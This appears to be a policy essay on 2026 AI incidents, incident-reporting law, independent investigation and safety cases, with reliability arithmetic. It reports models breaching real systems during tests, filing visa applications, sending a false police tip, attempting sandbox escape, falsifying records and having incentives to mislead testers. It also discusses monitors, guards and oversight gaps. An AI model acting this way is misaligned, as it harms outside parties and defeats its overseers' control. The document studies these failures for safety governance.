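### The visa applications

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs that same month, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). On July 30 it disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. If those three were the only cases, someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 2 per cent chance of finding any of them.

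Anthropic found two faults that recurred across the incidents. Its models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. If different models share such faults, lessons from one model may well apply to the next, which would support the case for staged release.

In October, Anthropic disclosed another case, in which it had asked a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in all. The department received one in May and 19 in August, processed none of them, and said that its systems were never compromised (Curi, Caputo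 and Fried 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

The applications did almost no damage, but they show how a problem can recur when it is discovered late. Anthropic found them only in late September. If it had noticed the single application filed in May, it could have changed the test before the other 19 went out. The August filings also came after Anthropic had said publicly that its models were reaching real systems during tests, so any corrections it had made by then did not prevent them.

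In July, another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. Anthropic has since revised how it evaluates models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

These cases are a small part of the total. Mills (2026) reports in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider a problem. Most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. For example, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs of a test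 that it could not complete otherwise. In some of the more serious cases, OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website.

### Who noticed the failures

Outsiders found several of the most important incidents. Hugging Face discovered the July breach. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported on August 4 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the hijacking.

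The companies found most of the other known cases by searching old records, often months after the event. KQED points out that other developers may have had such incidents without disclosing them, since no law requires them to tell the public. The known cases come mainly from the companies that looked hardest and from victims who could detect an attack and trace its source, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often models misbehave.

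Companies also have reasons not to investigate incidents. A candid report sets out what failed, which safeguards fell short and when engineers first knew of the problem. Hoefer observes that this information is just as useful to a prosecutor or someone suing the company as it is to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

### What companies have to report

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, said the breach of Hugging Face had not met the law's threshold. The law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm. It also covers some dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, but only outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were being evaluated at the time. The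 office later said the law was never intended to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

A similar rule for pressure vessels would have required Loy-Lange to report the explosion but none of the leaks. That may be enough for responding to disasters, but it is too little for learning from small failures before large ones happen. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future policy, because AI changes too quickly for legislators to know yet what rules they need. By that standard the reporting threshold is too high, since it excluded what OpenAI's chief executive called the most severe incident the company had seen. The report also concludes that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

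The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the July breach. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from an AI governance research organisation, notes that the EU rules require no independent investigation. They also do not require developers to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. A fault that OpenAI had reported could therefore remain in another company's tests.

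New York's RAISE Act created an agency to monitor incidents at large developers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object that the law identifies frontier models by the money and computing power needed to train them, although the danger from an agent depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. Developers also cannot observe what happens to open models, whose weights anyone can download, so Matias and Zhang want companies that build products on these models to report incidents too.

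After Anthropic's October disclosure, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, declared that reporting and repairing such incidents was "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that it did not say what would happen to a company that failed to comply. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance that suits staged release much better than SB 53 does. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. They also include near misses, and they ask developers to preserve evidence, look for root causes and strengthen controls before a system resumes work.

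The inclusion of near misses follows the practice of older industries, and Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, had already used a definition of "incident" that covered them. GovAI wants to make such reporting compulsory and to extend it to training, evaluation and internal use, which would have brought in both the July breach and the visa applications. It also recommends:

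- independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer
- rules on which data developers must preserve
- trial arrangements that give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly
- plans to fix each failure, with checks that the developer has carried them out and shared the lessons

The proposal on tracing agents would address a weakness seen in July, when Hugging Face knew that someone was attacking it but not who. Legal protection is the hardest to design. Companies will keep quiet if it is too weak, but if it is too generous, a company could avoid responsibility for carelessness by reporting it promptly. Compulsory reporting also cannot help with failures that the developer has not noticed. Anthropic could not have reported the visa application in May, because it did not find out until September.

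### How aviation investigates

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer. It decides what to examine and can demand records and testimony. The manufacturer's engineers help with the technical work, but the board directs them and reaches its own conclusions. It publishes its findings, and the government has to reply to its recommendations. US law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier to concentrate on causes. Pilots can report near misses in confidence to a NASA-run system, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

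METR had no such powers. OpenAI invited it in, agreed on seven questions with it, and could remove non-public information from the published account, although METR states that the account discloses any important removal. The agreement excluded the questions of whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. An outsider would need to answer these questions to judge whether OpenAI has corrected the fault.

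METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company had planned on two days, but it invited them back twice with more data, and each visit substantially changed their understanding. They had so much material that they left most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but investigators with a legal right of access would not have to worry about being invited again.

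Anthropic has since agreed to give METR broader access. METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. This is a clear improvement, but METR's access still depends on Anthropic's goodwill. In 2024, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents.

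Such an agency could run the same model hundreds of times in similar situations, an advantage over the NTSB, which cannot put the same pilot back in the same cockpit to see what happens. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to rerun every model involved in this way and to search training data for earlier cases. In July, METR could not run the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers.

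The slowness of investigations would be a disadvantage. The CSB took five years to publish its full report on the Loy-Lange explosion, and in that time an AI company would have replaced its model many times. An agency could publish early findings, as the CSB did in the year of the explosion, and concentrate on lessons about the organisation, which would still apply after the model was replaced.

### Two readings of 2026

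Supporters of staged release can say that the year went roughly as they would expect. Models failed in ways that nobody had fully foreseen, most of the failures did little damage, and people are now correcting them. Companies have built new monitors and searched their records, and OpenAI paused training on its most capable models. Mills reports that security researchers see simple fixes for some of what went wrong in July. Without the tests, the same faults might have appeared later in products with millions of users.

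According to Mills, some people at OpenAI regard the breach as a one-off because the test was unusual and the model was unreleased, and they expect future incidents to be less severe. They may be right, but this reading weakens the case for staged release, because correcting a one-off failure does little to prepare developers for the next system. If the breach was typical, more failures of the same kind are likely. The two faults that Anthropic found across its incidents suggest that at least some of the behaviour is typical.

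Critics put more weight on the warnings that OpenAI missed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the company seemed to have "continued business as usual" despite the warnings. Other AI executives and safety researchers told Mills that they had limited confidence that anyone could prevent all such behaviour. The new models are so persistent that developers would have to anticipate every route they might take, including routes that no person would think of, and trial and error was supposed to make that unnecessary.

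The critics have the better argument about how companies behaved. People could recover from the known incidents, with small exceptions such as the leaked images. But companies often noticed failures months late or learned of them from someone else, and in July OpenAI ran a larger test without first correcting the earlier faults. These are failures of practice, and a supporter can fairly reply that better monitoring and stricter rules would fix them. OpenAI's handling of its long-running model shows that a company can do much better when it begins with limited access and watches closely.

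Whether that remains true depends on how well people's ability to notice failures keeps up with models' ability to hide them. Agents in July were already trying to falsify their records, though they had no apparent wish to deceive people. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that nobody has a reliable way to prevent this. If they are right, staged release will become less dependable as models improve, because more failures will be of the hidden kind the MIRI engineer describes.

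Mowshowitz supports releasing models in stages for now, but thinks it is worthwhile only if developers also use it to learn when to stop. None of the conditions specifies when that is. A developer could settle this by stating before each stage which failures would halt the next one, and by letting someone outside the company check. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which left the company to judge its own readiness. By contrast, regulators decided when Boeing's 737 MAX could fly again.

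## The view that analysis and operating evidence belong in one safety case

Supporters of safety cases think a decision to use an AI system more widely should not rest on a hazard analysis alone or on records of the system's behavior alone. The analysts may have missed a danger, and the records may describe a model that the developer has since replaced. Supporters want the developer to combine both sources in one written argument that the system is acceptably safe, so that people outside the company can look for its weak points.

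Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer gives them convincing reasons to think otherwise. A company that follows this rule cannot widen access merely because nobody has shown the system is dangerous. Brundage accused OpenAI of wanting to widen access on that basis.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "this tank will hold its working pressure for three years". Evidence includes measurements, test results and records of use. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

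Suppose an inspector measures a tank's steel in 20 places and finds at least 8 millimetres in each. The working pressure requires 5 millimetres, and corrosion removes at most 1 millimetre a year, so the owner argues that the tank will be safe for three years. A critic can ask whether the 20 places included the thinnest spot. That question would have mattered at Loy-Lange, where a ring of old, thinned metal remained beside the new steel.

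In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby (2024) distinguish measured claims, which report what somebody observed, from useful claims, which are the conclusions people want to rely on. For example, "we found 8 millimetres in 20 places" is a measured claim, and "the steel is at least 8 millimetres thick everywhere" is a useful one. The developer has to justify the step from the measured claim to the useful one.

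In Bloomfield and Rushby's version of the method, critics can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any part of the argument. The developer must refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay in the document so later reviewers can see that someone has already considered them. Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how much each piece of evidence should raise a reader's confidence, and whether it would fit just as well if the claim were false.

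### A small safety case for a coding agent

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to write code for its internal systems for the next three months. Its main claim is that the agent will not cause serious harm to those systems. The claim covers one version of the model, working in a sandbox with no internet access. A hazard analysis, using a method such as STPA, has identified late shutdown as a danger, so the company bases its argument on timing. The figures below are invented.

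| Supporting claim | Evidence | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The analysts have found the important ways the agent could cause serious harm. | Two teams analysed the system separately and explained where their results differed. | Hazard analysis |
| The agent needs at least 40 minutes to cause serious harm. | Security specialists spent two weeks trying to cause harm with the agent in a copy of the sandbox. Their fastest attempt took 40 minutes. | Tests |
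| Staff shut down a misbehaving agent within 15 minutes. | In 30 drills, the slowest shutdown took 9 minutes. In two months of trial use, staff responded to 197 of 200 alerts within 15 minutes. | Tests and operating data |
| A shutdown ends the danger. | After every drill, staff checked that nothing the agent had started was still running. | Tests |

If all four claims are true, staff will stop the agent before it can do serious harm in any of the important ways.

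The operating data show that staff took more than an hour to respond to three alerts, all at weekends. The drills did not reveal this problem because the company had held them on weekdays. The claim about 15 minutes is therefore false as it stands. The company could restrict the agent to times when somebody is on duty, or pause it automatically if nobody responds in time. The company knows that an hour's delay matters from the hazard analysis and the specialists' 40-minute attempt, and could not have learned this from two months of harmless use.

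A critic could find a more serious gap. The company measured the time from each alert, but its argument depends on the time from the start of the misbehaviour, and the monitor may never raise an alert. The company must therefore also make a claim about how often the monitor detects misbehaviour. If the monitor catches 190 of 200 planted attempts, it misses one in 20, and the company then has to improve the monitor, restrict the agent or persuade reviewers to accept the risk. Outsiders can find such a gap only if the company has written down what it thinks each number proves.

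### The 2024 proposal for frontier AI

Safety cases emerged in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies had shown that a product was safe by following detailed design rules. As Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this approach because the rules did not encourage companies to thoroughly examine how their own systems could cause harm.

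Buhl and colleagues at GovAI proposed safety cases for AI when developers were beginning to publish safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that list dangerous capabilities and the precautions each one requires. A safety case would instead apply to a single system. The developer could start from its framework, but would also have to explain why a system that met the framework's conditions was safe enough to release. Buhl and colleagues thought this would suit a fast-changing technology, since developers could choose their own methods as long as they could defend the results.

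One sketch of a safety case covered an AI model that anyone with a free account could use. The objective was to keep the model's chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million a year. The developer would argue that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried (an inability argument). Experts would help set limits for dangerous capabilities, and tests would show that the model stayed below them. The sketch included a margin for expected improvements, such as a year of better tools and prompts, and the developer would have to write a new case once improvements exceeded it.

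Buhl and colleagues stress that the sketch is an illustration and might not be sound even for near-future systems. One weakness is that tests of what a model can do don't produce a figure such as one in ten million a year. To derive one from the tests, the developer would have to show that the experts had set the limits correctly and that a model below them was extremely unlikely to contribute to a disaster. Their examples of evidence include expert consultations, evaluations and forecasts, but no records of the system in use.

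The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) soon published a more detailed version for one danger, cyberattacks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to do serious harm with them.

### The criticism from York

Safety engineers at the University of York think writers on frontier AI have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers in safety-critical industries work on a safety case throughout a system's development and use, but writers on frontier AI have mostly described a document written to defend a finished model at release.

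Feakins and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where a system is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development. Test flights without a crash are only part of the argument. For an AI developer, the earlier decisions might include changing the training data to limit what a model learns about weapons. Managers might also consider, before building a new type of model, whether its reasoning would be harder to read.

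They also find that some authors leave out the argument. The AISI template links evidence directly to the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". A reader sees the test results and the conclusion but not the reasoning that connects them, which a critic would most want to examine.

The criticism about timing is slightly unfair to Buhl and colleagues. They used release as their main example, but they also mentioned that developers in some industries write a safety case before they build the system, and that safety cases could inform a decision to begin training. Still, recent events support the York researchers. The model mainly responsible for the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased, so a safety case written for its release would have come too late. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also warns that risks now emerge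 earlier, while developers are still building their systems.

Feakins and colleagues also think that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture may matter more as systems become more capable and remain hard to understand. They reject a suggestion that such arguments matter only for less capable systems. The coding-agent example supports their view, since the agent's safety depends on whether somebody is at work on a Sunday.

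### Warnings from critical-systems engineering

Bloomfield and Rushby, who come from outside the AI field, warn about the subject of a safety case as well as how people write it. They begin by asking what the system is. The FAA approves software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft, because the same program may be harmless in one setting and deadly in another. A frontier model has no single setting, since other companies build it into products that its developer may know nothing about.

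As a result, they say, much AI assurance resembles checking the quality of the metal used in an aircraft. Good metal is necessary, but nobody can tell from the metal alone whether the aircraft will be safe. They suggest that developers work through some representative uses in detail, including ordinary ones, instead of only the worst imaginable cases. They also want the system boundary to cover the model's users and the service that delivers the model, including how a company distributes updates.

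Aviation accidents show why these early decisions matter. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to check that a system met its safety requirements. They attribute the failures to the requirements, or to the hazard analysis and assumptions behind them. Their example is MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, where the designers did not properly account for a possible fault in a single sensor. An AI developer could make the same kind of mistake by testing a model thoroughly against the wrong requirements.

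How good a system has to be is partly a political question, because the people who benefit from it are often not the ones who bear the risk. The number of users also matters. If a model with 700 million weekly users seriously harmed one in a million of them each week, it would harm 700 people a week. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks can become intolerable when repeated on such a scale.

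They also separate how safe a system is from how confident anyone can be in that judgement. Suppose a developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe is one in ten million a year and is 95 per cent confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, the chance might be one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000 a year, which is 500 times the claimed figure. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so the developer can lower the risk more by looking for mistakes in the argument than by refining the claimed figure.

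Engineers usually get this confidence from a detailed understanding of how a system works, which nobody has for a frontier AI model. Developers therefore rely on methods such as random testing and red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby say these methods give very low confidence. They add that relying mainly on further training of the same model to fix problems is like having a fox guard a henhouse.

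They recommend adding guards, which are separate and much simpler components that check what the main system does and can stop it. The automatic pause in the coding-agent example is one. Engineers can test a timer far more thoroughly than a model, so a safety case that relies on the timer can be much stronger. But a guard works well only when checking is easier than doing the task. A timer can detect an unanswered alert, but not a hidden flaw in 10,000 lines of new code.

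### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On September 28, 2026, about two months after disclosing the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Developers would then make the safety argument much earlier, as the York researchers wanted. By contrast, the risk assessments in OpenAI's frontier governance framework cover models it has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally.

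OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. It presents its guidelines as an early step and was still putting them into practice when it published them.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's guidelines, describes what the documents should cover. Developers have to explain how they will keep training from producing misaligned behaviour and how they will contain and monitor the model. They should look for flawed training tasks that reward cheating, and check whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. They should also keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

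Once the safety case is complete, someone from another team writes a dissenting report. This person looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including a head of research or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the run. The executive responsible for the run also answers for the safety case in performance reviews.

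Under the guidelines, the company should also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem after approval that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. This addresses a failure from earlier in the year, when OpenAI ran a larger test without first correcting faults that smaller tests had revealed. Internal oversight bodies can read the safety cases, and auditors should get enough access to check them. After a serious incident, OpenAI should publish its findings and notify any outsiders affected as soon as possible.

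These rules are much more definite than a promise to resume training when the company feels confident. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and a manager who stops a run may delay a product that the company badly wants to release. It is not yet known whether a reviewer will use the veto.

### An argument that runs out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses both analysis and operating experience to assess models already in use. It makes eight main claims about the danger that Anthropic's models might be misaligned. To support the claim that severe, hidden and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, it combines experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed adversarial training, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour.

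The claims are not equally strong. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model had such misalignment. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claims that no such misalignment exists and that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities.

METR examined the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

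An argument from limited capabilities stops holding as models improve. In the coding-agent example, staff have 15 minutes to stop an agent that needs 40 minutes to do serious harm. If the next model needs only 10, the argument fails, even if the staff, the monitor and the sandbox are as good as before. Nobody will notice unless somebody repeats the test. This is why Buhl and colleagues wanted each case to state how much improvement it allowed for.

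Anthropic's assessments have become less reassuring. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) found a "very low" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The August 2026 report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on a personal website.

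The same commentary points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated AI research have saturated, meaning that models do too well on them for the tests to measure how capable they are. A developer can use a hard test to show that a model is below a dangerous level only while the model still fails it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

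Buhl and colleagues say that once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, its developer has to argue that the safeguards are effective or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. They admit that nobody yet knows how to support such claims reliably for much more capable systems. Claims about safeguards also need continual evidence from use. Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers guarding against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. During that time, any safety case that relied on the classifier would have contained a false claim that rereading the argument would not have exposed.

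### Confirmation bias and how to counter it

Leveson objects to making safety cases at all, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't (confirmation bias). An analyst using STPA, by contrast, succeeds by finding ways the system could cause a loss. Buhl and colleagues list Leveson among the critics who think safety cases can give a false sense of assurance.

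Supporters largely accept that the danger is real. Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of assurance. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to confirm a decision it has already made. Supporters also have little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues found few empirical studies, although most practitioners consider the method effective. Practitioners' opinion is weak evidence, because they may have the same confirmation bias.

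The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has made the related argument that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This answers Greenblatt well but Leveson only partly, because a biased team can collect evidence for years and still look in the wrong places.

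One remedy is to give somebody the job of disagreeing. OpenAI's dissenting report is an example, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. Feakins and colleagues are less enthusiastic about "risk cases", a similar idea that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected. However, risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases rather than add to them, as a dissenting report does.

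Disagreement helps only if someone with the power to act on it listens. Months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments, two employees warned senior executives that security was inadequate. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. Under the new guidelines, the training team would have to answer such a warning if it appeared in the dissenting report, and any senior reviewer could act on it.

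Employees also have to feel safe disagreeing. OpenAI later fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped to lead its work on safety cases. In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and disagree openly. They have an obvious interest in the dispute, and they acknowledge that there are other accounts of what happened. But if they are right about the fear, employees asked to write dissenting reports may leave out what their managers least want to read. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and blamed the company's culture for its lack of care. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

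Independent review is the other main remedy, because outsiders have less reason to want the argument to succeed. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from models automating research was very low, and concluded that the company had not adequately supported it. Preparing for an outside review can also reveal mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's July search of its cybersecurity tests had missed a set of records, which the company noticed only while assembling material for METR. Those records contained a fourth case of unauthorised access to real systems, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

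Reviewers can criticise only what they can see. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of its report, and the company had the right to veto their review, though it removed nothing. METR later had much wider access for its study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, but the removal means the public has to trust METR's conclusions without being able to check most of the reasons for them.

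Dissent and review can correct bias in a sound method, but some critics doubt that a sound method exists. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to judge complicated documents by intuition, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and Westover expects them to approve dangerous systems as a result. A safety case that covers only release would also miss some risks, such as the theft of a model that the company never meant to release.

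The burden of proof offers a partial answer. If nobody can write a convincing case for a dangerous model, a reviewer who follows the rule has to refuse permission, and the method has worked. Westover doubts that reviewers would refuse in practice, and the treatment of the two employees at OpenAI makes this doubt hard to dismiss. An outside body with the power to refuse permission would be under less commercial pressure than a company's own executives, but METR had no such power when it rejected Anthropic's argument in May.

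## How much failure-free operation proves and what analysis adds

Some people, such as Downer and the supporters of staged release, want operating data before they accept that a system is safe. Others, who rely on analysis or deep understanding, reply that nobody can collect enough data about rare disasters. Simple arithmetic shows how rare a failure must be for that reply to be correct, and how far analysis can make up for the missing data.

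### The rule of three

If an AI agent fails at one task in 1,000 on average, and the tasks are independent, its chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. A company that sees the agent complete 3,000 tasks without a failure can therefore be 95 per cent confident that it fails at fewer than one task in 1,000.

The same reasoning works for any small failure rate p. The chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn), where e is about 2.718. This falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3, so the company needs about 3/p clean trials. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

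To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Downer cites a figure of 114,000 years, which is one billion hours. A system that failed once in a billion hours on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of running that long without a failure.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same method to driverless cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

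Driverless cars will have some accidents, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed when failures occur.

| What the developer wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The true rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
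| The rate is 20 per cent lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

The mileages in the last row give the developer an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Testing injury rates takes far fewer miles than testing death rates because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths.

The rule of three assumes that the system and its use stay the same, that the trials are independent, and that someone would notice any failure. If a company's monitors catch only half of all failures, it needs twice as many clean trials to support the same claim. Thousands of nearly identical tasks prove less than the same number of varied ones. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how assessors can include their doubts about independence in the calculation and still reach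 a cautious conclusion.

AI models accumulate hours of use much faster than cars do. At a billion hours a week, three billion hours would take three weeks. Developers therefore have plenty of data on failures that could happen in any conversation. They have much less on failures that need a rare opportunity, because only conversations that offer the opportunity test for the failure.

### Ways around the long test

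The requirement of one failure in a billion hours dates from 1974. According to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* in Communications of the ACM, the FAA first proposed that computerised flight controls should never fail, just as wings never fall off. Engineers could not design to that standard, so the agency settled for a predicted rate that manufacturers could show "by analysis". Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

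In 1993, two pairs of researchers asked whether anyone could confirm such a prediction for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for a single failure.

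Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to see whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug they find and projecting the improvement forward. The first few fixes helped a lot. In one program, six fixes cut the chance of failure per input from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. But if the same trend continued, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Debugging slows down because the most frequent faults show up first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time.

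Another shortcut is redundancy, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and a vote among their outputs decides the result. Engineers have to assume that the versions fail independently. Leveson and John Knight tested that assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that testing can expose shared failures only if they are fairly common. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers could test the versions for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. They might then assume independence and estimate a failure rate for the system that is hundreds of times too low.

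Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers can test it to the same standard in about 16 days. This does not help with a flight computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second. It could help with a simple safeguard for AI, such as a switch that cuts off an agent's access, provided that the fast tests are realistic.

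According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who starts with no information about a program and watches it run without failure should expect even odds that it will run for as long again. After a thousand such hours, that person should give even odds to another thousand. Someone who expects a million hours after a test of only a thousand must have expected them almost as confidently before the test.

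Littlewood and Strigini then looked for evidence that could justify such a strong starting belief. A developer's past record helps less than one might expect. If a method has produced ten excellent programs in ten attempts, and nothing else is known about it, their formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next program will also be excellent. A mathematical proof covers a description of the program and its surroundings, so it will not reveal a mistake in that description. They conclude that several kinds of evidence together justify more confidence than any one of them, but not dramatically more.

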